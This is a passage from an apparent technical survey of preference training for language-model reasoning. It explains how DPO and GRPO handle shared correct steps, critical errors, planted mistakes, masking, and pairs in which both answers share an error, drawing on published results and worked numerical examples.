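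A model rarely words two sampled solutions the same way, so the correct steps they share rarely cancel exactly in real pairs. If the rejected answer had begun "Four pens at 3 dollars come to 12", the exact cancellation would have ended at the first word, and DPO would also have lowered the probability of the correct first step.

Sound tokens often get a smaller push than the error, which limits the damage a little. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient with respect to the logits has length √2(1 − p), as in the previous section. If the model gave the wrong total a probability of 0.3 and the final "2" a probability of 0.95, the lengths are 0.99 and 0.07. The sound "2" therefore gets about a fourteenth of the push on the error. But a long solution has hundreds of such tokens, and a sound step to which the model gave a low probability, such as an unusual substitution, gets pushed about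 as hard as a mistake.

Exact cancellation also has a drawback when the model still gives a correct shared opening low probability, because DPO does nothing directly to raise it. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on structured output such as JSON, points this out. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with separate logits at each position, a training step leaves the opening's probability unchanged. In a real network, all positions share parameters, so that probability can change even though the opening contributes nothing to the gradient.

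### Choosing the critical step

The idea that a rejected solution should isolate the critical mistake comes largely from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* by Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on these solutions, then sampled wrong solutions from the fine-tuned models.

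The value function from reinforcement learning can be used to find which step made a solution fail. A step's value Q is the probability of reaching the right final answer if the model continues from there, and its advantage is the change in Q from the step before. Suppose the values along a failed solution are 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The third step has an advantage of −0.7 and ruined the solution. The fourth has an advantage of 0, so there is no reason to penalize it.

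Q is unknown, but one can estimate it by letting the model finish the solution several times from each step. Setlur and colleagues did this for eight wrong solutions per problem. They scored each step by the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, so a step from which 50% of continuations succeed scores 0.97, and one from which 2% succeed scores 0.10. The first step with the lowest score is the "first pit", an idea from earlier work by Hwang and colleagues. Setlur and colleagues used the solution up to and including this step as the rejected answer.

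DPO trained on these pairs was as accurate as SFT trained on eight times as many synthetic problems. Training only on the model's own correct solutions gave just a twofold gain. Ordinary DPO, which paired correct and incorrect solutions without regard to steps, did no better than SFT, and tuning β did not fully prevent it from getting worse. The eightfold gain is measured in number of problems and does not include the compute used to generate continuations.

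Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(advantage/β), provided that the two answers in each pair share all their steps up to the critical one. Their practical version doesn't guarantee this, because the chosen answer is a complete correct solution that may start differently from the rejected one. Training therefore still penalizes sound steps before the critical one to some extent. Cutting off the rejected solution at the critical step prevents this only for the steps after it, but apparently that was enough for a large gain.

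Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses pairs that do share their opening. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the correct steps c before the first mistake become part of the context, and the pair consists of one correct next step s⁺ and one incorrect next step s⁻:

L = −log σ(β log [π(s⁺ | x, c)/π_ref(s⁺ | x, c)] − β log [π(s⁻ | x, c)/π_ref(s⁻ | x, c)]).

In the shopping example, the pair would consist of "With the notebook that is 17" and "With the notebook that is 18", without the subtraction that follows.

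*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists several ways developers get step-level pairs: labelling by a stronger model, tree search over possible next steps, and changing a suspect step to see whether the outcome changes. *GPO* (2025), whose method trains from critical steps, reports that its DPO variant beat ordinary DPO on all seven scores compared, by 1.05 to 6.67 points.

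The approach also applies to agents that search for information over many turns. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs in which both continuations start from the same question, search history and evidence. A teacher model reviews each decision in a failed search and proposes a correction only if it can identify a specific error. Other decisions yield no pair, because a sensible query may occur in a search that later goes wrong. BOUND's agent beat one given supervised fine-tuning on complete search records by 5.6 points on the question-answering benchmark Bamboogle. Because that baseline didn't use preference pairs, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of not penalizing sound decisions.

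### Planting errors in correct steps

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) present RISE, a method that puts mistakes into correct solutions instead of looking for them in wrong ones. They first counted Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH and found that about 75% were small slips inside an otherwise reasonable step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term.

They built the training set from about 9,000 problems:

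1. The model samples five solutions to a problem. One correct and one incorrect solution form an ordinary full-solution pair.
2. For each step of the correct solution, the same model gets an instruction to plant an error of a given type by replacing, swapping or deleting something. Only about ten tokens change.
3. A filter on edit distance discards edits that changed too much.
4. One edited step per problem for Qwen2, or three for Llama-3.1, joins the full-solution pair. The original step is the chosen answer and the edited step is the rejected one.

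A small model can do the editing, since almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a calculation. The developer also knows where the error was inserted, so nobody has to find it.

The loss is the sum of three terms. The first is a step-level DPO loss on the edited steps, with the earlier steps as context. The second is ordinary DPO on full solutions. The third is an SFT term with a weight of 0.05, which applies only when the chosen text is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model.

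Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 85.4 to 88.4 on GSM8K and from 52.2 to 59.9 on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 84.0 to 87.9 on GSM8K and from 48.3 to 51.0 on MATH. Models with 70 billion parameters or more gained between 0.3 and 1.4 points on these benchmarks. The planted errors account for only part of these gains. Qwen2-7B reached about 58 on MATH with either the edited pairs or the full-solution pairs alone, so adding the edited pairs to the full-solution pairs raised its score by less than 2 points.

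The better evidence for RISE is which kinds of error became rarer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution, then checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and confirmed 46. RISE reduced the number of substitution errors and omitted terms, while ordinary DPO reduced neither. Misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, which the edits had not introduced, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. So the model learned to avoid roughly the kinds of error that the edits introduced, and few others.

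### Why these near-copies helped

The edited pairs are near-copies, and the previous section showed that training on near-copies can lower the probability of the chosen answer's text after the first difference. RISE mostly avoids this because each edited pair covers a single step. The earlier steps are the same in both answers and cancel exactly, and at most about a sentence follows the planted error. The difference between the answers is also what the developer wants to teach, whereas two refusals differ only in ways unrelated to refusing.

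Removing the SFT term lowered accuracy on MATH by only 0.5 points for Qwen2 and 0.3 for Llama, so the term seems less important than one might expect. The number of edited pairs mattered more. Qwen2's accuracy fell with more than one pair per problem, and Llama's peaked at three. This fits with displacement building up, but so much similar data could hurt in other ways.

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, made near-copies in the opposite direction, from wrong to right, and got a much worse result from DPO. They sampled wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible, discarding any corrected solution in which more than 60% of the text was new. DPO on the remaining pairs, about 4,000, raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 46.8 to 46.9. SFT on the corrected solutions raised it to 50.5 but made the model worse at following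 instructions. Late in DPO training, the score of the chosen answers stopped growing while the score of the rejected answers dropped sharply.

Lin and Han's remedy is to score each answer separately. In the notation of the earlier sections, with s⁺ and s⁻ for the two DPO scores, the simpler version of their loss is

L = −log σ(s⁺) − log σ(−s⁻).

The gradient of the separate loss pushes the chosen answer up with weight σ(−s⁺) and the rejected answer down with weight σ(s⁻), each multiplied by β. At the start both weights are 0.5, so the pushes on a shared opening cancel, as in DPO. Suppose displacement then lowers s⁺ to −1 and s⁻ to −3. DPO's margin is 2, so it gives both answers a weight of 0.12. The separate loss gives the chosen answer 0.73 and the rejected answer 0.05, so it mainly works by raising the chosen answer's probability, and the net push on the shared opening is upward.

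This version scored 51.5 on the maths benchmarks, and a variant with a moving threshold scored 52.1. The rejected answers contributed to these scores: a control trained without them, using only −log σ(s⁺), scored 45.3, below the untrained model. This is partly because training only on the chosen answer also makes the opening it shares with the wrong answer more likely.

The two papers don't settle when DPO can learn from near-copies. Lin and Han used a stronger starting model and whole solutions, with long endings after the correction. Their DPO run also lacked the SFT term and the ordinary pairs that RISE includes. Any of these could explain the different results, but the theory predicts only the effect of the long endings.

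### Masking what should not count

If the developer knows which tokens make the real difference between the two answers, the simplest remedy is to leave the others out of the loss. Ant Group's Ling team did this in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on its Ling models. After ordinary DPO, the model's answers were still poorly organised and didn't always follow formatting instructions. The team added another DPO stage using pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, and masked everything except the formatting.

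The mask matters even though both answers contain the same reasoning, because shared text after the first difference doesn't cancel in the DPO loss. Without the mask, DPO would have lowered the probability of valid reasoning in the rejected answer because of a misplaced heading.

The extra stage raised all seven scores that the Ling team reports. The score on a set of Chinese college entrance questions rose from 57.14 to 63.74, and the MATH score rose from 80.16 to 80.62. The team attributes the gains to the model losing fewer marks on formatting. They compared the model only before and after the stage, so the results don't show how much the mask itself contributed.

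For reasoning errors, developers have no clean list of tokens to mask, so several methods give parts of the answer graded weights instead. *2D-DPO* (2024) scores each segment of both answers and penalizes the better parts of a rejected answer less. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares the gradient of each rejected token with that of the chosen answer and with the average gradient over the chosen answers in the dataset. A token with a similar gradient gets a smaller penalty, because suppressing it would also suppress something desirable. This addresses the gradient entanglement that Yuan described, but with a correction for each token instead of one for the whole pair.

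### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning without any preference pairs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt gets an advantage,

A = (r − μ)/σ_r,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of r within the group. Training multiplies the gradient of every token in the attempt by this one number. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem: the algorithm can tell good attempts from bad ones but can't tell good tokens from bad ones within an attempt.

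*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) shows that when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, GRPO amounts to preference training between the group of right answers and the group of wrong ones. If six of eight attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO therefore penalizes a wrong answer most on problems the model usually solves, where I expect the answer to be nearly right.

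Deng and colleagues measured the harm one problem at a time. They applied a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed, and then reset the model. The log-probability barely rose on many problems and fell on some. It usually rose much more when they repeated the update without the wrong answers. On the problems with the smallest gains from the original update, the answers marked wrong tended to be almost right, or right but in the wrong format.

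In one of their examples, the problem is to count the primes below 30 that are also odd. In the wrong attempt, the model lists the primes correctly and then looks for those that also appear in a list of odd numbers, which is a sound method. But its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of that attempt equally.

Discarding the wrong answers altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over five maths benchmarks from 41.14 to 39.84. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on selected tokens. Their method, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong answer by how strongly penalising it would lower the likelihood of the right answers in the same group, using inner products of hidden vectors much as CHES does. In the example about primes, words like "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high. Removing the penalty on high-scoring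 tokens increased the right answers' likelihood gains on every problem tested, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

| Model | Training problems | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaler | 37.80 | 39.60 |
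| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The average scores all improved, but they are based on very few problems. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on the AMC competition set, which is five problems out of 40, and scored lower on two of the larger benchmarks. The evidence from the single-update measurements that the mechanism is real is much stronger than the evidence from these scores that fixing it makes a better model.

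Later papers look for the same effect in other settings and try more direct remedies. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools, and finds more harm when wrong answers resemble right ones or when the model assigns them low probability. *ScalePRM* (2025) sets the advantage to zero on correct steps in failed solutions. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) goes further with VPPO, which finds the first mistake using a process reward model that scores individual steps. VPPO then rewards part of the text before the mistake and penalises only what comes after. The paper reports consistent gains over GRPO-style training that rewards only final answers.

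*Know When to Stop* (2026) criticizes VPPO for depending on a separate model and on a single boundary between good and bad. A long attempt may go wrong, recover and go wrong again. *Know When to Stop* instead divides an attempt wherever the model's own intermediate answer changes, which needs no extra model. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) relies on a teacher. In its two-step arithmetic example, a right and a wrong attempt both contain the correct intermediate result 20, and the teacher gives that token a probability above 0.9. The method therefore protects the token in the wrong attempt, where GRPO would lower its probability.

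### The cost of finding the error

In RISE the developer plants the error, but in all the other methods someone or something has to find it. Finding it by sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. At five continuations per step, a wrong solution with six steps needs at least 30. Setlur and colleagues used eight wrong solutions per problem, which brings the total to at least 240 per problem. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used at least eight continuations per step to label data for its Step-DPO comparison.

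Even then the estimates are noisy. Suppose a solution has ten sound steps, and the model would go on to succeed 30% of the time from each of them. If five continuations are sampled from a step, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the sound step looks hopeless. If the estimates are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten steps is 84%. With eight continuations per step, it is about 45%. A low estimate may also mean only that the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

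Asking a model to read the solution and point to the mistake takes less work. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model being trained does this for its own failed solutions, with instructions to pick the step where the reasoning first went wrong, not the later one where the error becomes visible. This distinction is hard to make. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures of coding agents, found the right step in only 19–26% of cases when the error lay in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54–57% when it lay near the middle. It often picked a later step, where a flawed plan first led to visibly wrong code. Human annotators also disagree somewhat about where a run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.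 According to the paper, some runs have no single first mistake because they fail through several weak decisions in a row.

Placing the boundary too late is usually worse than placing it too early. If it is too early, training penalises a few sound steps, as ordinary DPO would have done. If it is too late, the real mistake ends up in the protected part, where Step-DPO treats it as correct context and VPPO may reward it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes a similar argument for web agents, where a teacher rewrites a failed run from the first step after which success is impossible. Starting too early only adds unnecessary rewriting, but rewriting that starts after that step can't save the run. The teacher is therefore instructed to find the earliest error, and in a check of 200 failed runs, most of its wrong guesses were too early. The late guesses in *TrajAudit* suggest that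 a developer can't rely on guesses erring early without such an instruction.

A wrong estimate can also reinforce itself. Setlur and colleagues describe a faulty step after which the model often still reaches the right answer on the training problems. The step's estimated value is then too high, so training makes it more common, and its estimated value rises further in the next round. They also tested a model that had memorised its training data for a toy task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Only the first turn out of the centre is difficult, and the model already seemed to handle it well on the training graphs, so the estimates didn't mark it as critical. Per-step DPO ended with the same test error as SFT. From earlier checkpoints, before the model had memorised the data, the same procedure identified the critical turn and the test error dropped sharply.

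## When both answers contain the same error

Finding the mistake in a rejected solution helps only if the chosen solution avoids it. On hard questions, the chosen solution often contains the same mistake, because a model that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it again. A judge who has to pick a winner then picks a wrong answer, and the pair enters the dataset with the same error in both answers.

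SFT on the chosen answer would teach the model an error that both answers contain, while preference training mostly leaves the model's tendency to make that error unchanged. This is an improvement, but it also means that no number of such pairs will correct the error.

### What a reward model learns about a shared error

In the three-feature example, the sound method got no credit because both answers had it. For the same reason, an error in both answers gets no penalty, however often training repeats the pair. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 on the error all give the same loss. A reward model trained only on such pairs can rank answers well on everything else, but its training doesn't teach it to prefer an answer without the error.

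A neural reward model has no separate weight for each feature, so raising its score for one feature can also raise its score for an error it represents similarly. Suppose both answers cite an invented study and the judge prefers the more detailed one. Training raises the score for detail. If the model represents invented studies as a kind of detail, their score rises too, even though no pair had an invented study in only one answer.

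### What remains of the error in DPO

In DPO, the cancellation is exact only where the same words follow the same text. Suppose both answers to a question about Australia name Sydney as the capital, but in different sentences. Write p⁺ for the probability of "Sydney" at that point in the chosen answer and p⁻ for its probability in the rejected answer. Suppose also that one parameter b, a general tendency to name Sydney, adds to the logit of "Sydney" in both places. The derivative of log p with respect to b is 1 − p, so the pair pushes b in proportion to

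(1 − p⁺) − (1 − p⁻) = p⁻ − p⁺.

If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.6 in both answers, b doesn't move. If the probability is 0.3 in the chosen answer and 0.6 in the rejected one, the push is +0.3 and the error becomes more likely. Swapping the two probabilities gives −0.3. SFT on a chosen answer with p⁺ = 0.3 would give +0.7. The direction of DPO's push thus depends on which answer the policy assigns the error a higher probability in, not on whether the claim is true. Over many pairs these pushes should roughly cancel, unless the policy consistently assigns lower probabilities to tokens in the chosen answers, for instance because another model wrote them.

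Updates to parameters that respond to only one of the two contexts don't cancel, so the model becomes more likely to make the error after text like the chosen answer's and less likely to make it after text like the rejected answer's.

Adding an SFT term, the oldest remedy for likelihood displacement, removes much of this protection. The error still cancels out in the DPO part of the loss, but the SFT term trains the model to reproduce everything in the chosen answer, including the error.

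### Ranking wrong answers

Because a shared error doesn't distinguish the two answers, the model learns from their other differences. Those differences can be worth learning if one answer is less wrong than the other. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model can improve by training only on pairs of wrong answers.

The experiments used four tasks in which some wrong answers are measurably closer to the truth than others. In one, the model looks for the shortest path through a network. If that path has length 5, an answer of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. In the other tasks, the model fills in three blanks using known facts, writes a biography, or answers a multiple-choice question about common sense.

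Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each produced ten answers per question, and the researchers discarded the correct ones. To simulate a task with no known solution, they picked the better of two wrong answers without consulting the correct answer, which they used only to check their picks.

| Rule for picking the less wrong answer | Picks that were correct |
|---|---|
| The longer answer | 47% |
| The answer that appears more often among the samples | 57% |
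| The answer with the higher probability under Llama-3-8B | 58% |
| GPT-4o compares the two, and its verdict survives reversing their order | 62% |
| GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 5 | 71% |

The average accuracy over all the methods was 55.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scoring result covers only the tenth of pairs with the widest gap in scores. On the half of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4o's scores were right 64% of the time. GPT-4o was about a fifth less accurate on its own wrong answers than on those of the other two models, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to rank its own failures.

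Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 of these pairs at a time. The table shows the runs on Llama's own wrong answers, with labels taken from the GPT-4o scores that had the widest gaps. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy before | After wrong-only pairs | After right-over-wrong pairs | Calibration error, before and after wrong-only pairs |
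|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks | 55.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 23.5 → 31.5 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 7.5 | not tested | 57.6 → 56.1 |
| Common sense | 66.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 5.3 → 2.0 |
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 64.9 → 57.8 |

Across all runs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points and calibration error fell by 4.4. Calibration improved less consistently than accuracy, and got worse in half of the fill-in-the-blank runs and half of the common-sense runs.

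Training can also make a model's errors smaller without making many more of its answers correct. After Llama was trained on shortest paths, its wrong answers to a different network problem, maximum flow, were much closer to the correct ones, but it solved hardly any more of the problems.

More accurate labels didn't reliably help. Training on the same kind of pairs, labelled by the true measure of wrongness, gave only 18.2% accuracy on shortest paths, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4o's fallible scores. GPT-4o may have favoured answers with clearer working. If so, the model was again learning from some other difference between the answers. The test sets had only about 60 questions each, and about 40 in one task, so the rise in accuracy across nearly all the runs is better evidence than any single comparison.

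### Preferring three headings to two

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even if both answers in a pair are worse than what the model already produces. SFT on the chosen answers would make the model worse, but it can still learn something useful from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

Their cleanest test uses a trait that a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with bold section headings and, for the experiment, treated more headings as better. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. They then had it write answers with exactly two, three or nine headings and trained it on about 16,000 examples.

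| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Both answers in the three-over-two pairs have too few headings, but the rejected answer has even fewer. The model trained with DPO learned from that difference and not from the shortage the answers share, while the model trained with SFT copied the shortage.

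The result of 81.1 also shows that training on a preference for three headings over two doesn't teach a model that ten might be too many. The trained model put nearly every word of some answers in bold. The exact number isn't very informative, since SFT on nine headings also overshot, to 24.6. But reversing the pairs reversed the effect, which is strong evidence that the model learned from the difference between the two answers.

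### Ties between equally flawed answers

The run with three headings on both sides is a tie, and it barely changed the count. Theory predicts this for ties with random labels. If each of two equally flawed answers wins half the time, the average push on the margin m between them is proportional to

½σ(−m) − ½σ(m) = ½ − σ(m).

This is zero when the margin m is zero and negative when m is positive. Random labels therefore teach the model to score the two answers equally, which is correct. But if the judge breaks ties by picking the longer answer, the model learns to prefer longer answers.

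Even randomly labelled ties aren't always safe. Razin and colleagues picked winners at random between two refusals, and the refusal rate still dropped. The margin between two refusals may be right while both become less likely. Geng's tied run shows only that the number of headings was preserved.

Developers therefore often drop ties. Yao and colleagues left out pairs in which the judge saw no difference. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, did the same for a dataset of about 4.5 million pairs of tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to query a database or run a program. Their filters, which also removed duplicates and calls too hard to compare, kept 46.8% of the candidate pairs.

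Dropping ties doesn't remove every shared error, though. In TOUMAII, the chosen call always comes from a successful conversation, but it may be a mistake that the agent corrected a turn later. The filter removes the pair if the rejected call repeats that mistake exactly. But if the rejected call also gets an argument wrong, the pair stays, and the model learns only about the argument.

### Training on answers from weaker models

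The gains are much smaller with real answers than with counted headings. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1,091. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1,176, on what was left and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. DPO on the pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

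The 0.6-point gain is modest, but a control experiment suggests it wasn't due to chance. Geng's team trained the same model to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the average rose to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2.

In their most striking result, Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3 using answers from much smaller models. Tülu 3's preference data came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but used no judge. They took every chosen answer from Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over eleven benchmarks, the starting model averaged 57.2, the official Tülu 3 model 63.0 and the model trained on the new pairs 63.4. The 0.4-point lead means little because the researchers picked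 their best run from five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team had done.

The student's rise from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH may be partly due to chosen answers that were better than its own, since Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote them, scores 63.1. A weaker pair of models gives a cleaner test. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K, below the starting model's 76.0, yet training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its score to 79.8.

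Training on pairs from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also made the student easier to jailbreak, meaning that a user could more easily trick it into answering harmful requests. Its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen2.5-3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B, but training on the official Tülu 3 data also lowered the student's score, to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share probably explain much of the fall.

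### Why the errors of two weak teachers can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression with answers 0 and 1. Each input x is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the right answer is 1 if ⟨θ*, x⟩ ≥ 0, where θ* is the true vector. The student and its two teachers are also vectors, and the accuracy of each depends only on its angle to θ*. The better teacher's answer y⁺ is always the chosen one, even when it is wrong.

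The student gives answer 1 with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩), so the gradient of its log-probability for an answer y is (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))x. The loss here is simply the difference of the two log-probabilities, without DPO's weight σ(−m). A step on one pair moves the student in the direction

(y⁺ − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))x − (y⁻ − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))x = (y⁺ − y⁻)x.

The training signal from a preference pair is zero whenever the two teachers, the models that wrote the answers, agree, so an error they share cancels exactly. The student learns only from their disagreements, in which the better teacher is right more often.

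Suppose the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and their errors are otherwise unrelated. They give the same answer to about 56% of inputs, including 13% on which both are wrong. Only the better teacher is right on 27%, and only the weaker teacher is right on 17%, and the signal comes from the difference between these two numbers.

On average, the steps point along θ⁺ − θ⁻, the difference between the two teachers' vectors after scaling them to length 1. Write α⁺, α⁻ and α₀ for the cosines of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student with θ*. Write e⁺, e⁻ and e₀ for the parts of their scaled vectors perpendicular to θ*, which represent their systematic errors. Training starts to improve the student if

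(α⁺ − α⁻)(1 − α₀²) > α₀⟨e₀, e⁺ − e⁻⟩.

The left side measures the useful signal, and the right side measures how much training reinforces errors the student already makes. An error shared by both teachers cancels in e⁺ − e⁻. An error is harmful when the student shares it with the better teacher but not with the weaker one. When only the weaker teacher shares the student's error, training helps to remove it.

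If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right side is close to zero in high dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student. But training also has to stop in time, because a student that kept moving along θ⁺ − θ⁻ forever would end up 57% accurate in this example, worse than either teacher.

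The assumption of random errors fits language models least well, because they learn from much of the same text and pick up many of the same misconceptions. The theorem also allows only two possible answers, so two wrong teachers always give the same wrong answer. Two language models can be wrong in different ways, and training on the pair then teaches a model to prefer one falsehood over another.

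### When most pairs contain no right answer

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often pairs of this kind contain exactly one right answer. They built seven datasets, each pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Three datasets used maths problems from GSM8K, and four used questions from MuSiQue, which require a search agent to combine facts from several documents.

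| | Search (MuSiQue) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with exactly one right answer | 17.6–21.3% | 18.8–23.6% |
| Correct labels among those pairs | 84.5–89.1% | 66.3–66.8% |
| Gain in Qwen3-8B's average score | 0.2–3.0 | 0.8–4.7 |

According to Sun and colleagues, both answers are wrong in most of the remaining pairs. That is plausible for MuSiQue, where the source models do poorly, but hard to believe for GSM8K, where the same models solve 62% to 84% of the test problems. Both answers are probably correct in many of those GSM8K pairs, or the automatic check missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

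The maths labels show that model size is an imperfect guide to which answer is correct. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the larger model had given the wrong one about a third of the time. Geng's team had found that choosing the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs, but GPT-4o's preferences can also be wrong.

The search datasets show more directly what a model learns from a label when it can't learn correctness. Sun and colleagues had a model examine 500 runs of each trained agent. Qwen3-8B originally verified the information it found in 57.2% of runs and adapted its search to earlier results in 23.6%. Training on pairs from the Search-R1 family changed these figures to 5.3% and 88.9%, while training on pairs from the Qwen3 family changed them to 75.9% and 14.7%. Both rounds of training used the same labeling rule and the same source of questions,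 and both improved the average score, but the agents picked up different habits depending on which two models had written the answers.

Scores fell in one family, the ZeroSearch search agents, which are trained against a language model that imitates a search engine. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the answers of the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch agent to those of the 3-billion-parameter agent lowered its F1 score (word overlap with the right answer) on MuSiQue by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two agents trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so came to differ in ways unrelated to quality, but they didn't test this explanation.

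The drop may also be due to chance. When the team retrained its other search models with three random seeds, MuSiQue scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points. A second family, SSRL, failed in a similar way, which makes the result somewhat more credible. The training method may also explain the drop. For search, the team replaced DPO with ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, because DPO had damaged the format of the agent's commands. With an SFT term, errors in the chosen answers no longer cancel.

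### When to keep a pair with a shared error

A shared error does little harm if the answers also differ in something worth learning and the loss gives equal weight to raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected answer's. For example, two explanations may contain the same outdated figure, but the chosen one may be much clearer. A model trained on that pair with DPO can learn to write more clearly, and its tendency to repeat the figure will mostly stay the same.

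The error stays uncorrected if every pair in the dataset has it in both answers or in neither. To correct it, a developer needs pairs in which only the rejected answer has the error. These needn't be the majority, since only about a fifth of the pairs in Sun's search datasets contained exactly one right answer. But if the model makes the same mistake in every sample, more sampling won't produce such pairs, and the right answer has to come from another source. In Yao's results on filling blanks, accuracy was 80.5% with right answers on the chosen side, compared with 58.4% without.

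It is harder to say when a chosen answer is too poor to use. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The 1.5B model scores 11.4 points below the student on average. Using its answers as the chosen ones still helped, but less than the quality gap predicted. No dataset had worse chosen answers, so we don't know how poor they must be to do damage. Some researchers give the quality of the chosen answer far more weight, as a later section explains. If the loss has a strong SFT term, chosen answers well below the student's level are too poor to use because the model learns to imitate them.

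Training can also fail when both answers in a pair are good. When the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, the student performed worse than before training. Both answers were far better than the student's own, and DPO made both less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student unlearned good behaviour that both answers shared.

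## When the final answer and the reasoning disagree

In most preference data for reasoning tasks, a program labels a solution as chosen if its final answer matches the reference answer and as rejected if it doesn't. The program ignores the reasoning steps, so a lucky guess can be chosen over a careful solution with an error in its last line.

Researchers also label responses by their final answers in tasks other than maths. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an agent's action on a phone had worked. Each response states what the action should achieve, weighs the evidence from two screenshots and ends with a yes or no. For the DPO stage, the researchers labelled responses by the yes or no alone, although DPO trains the model on the whole response, including the explanation.

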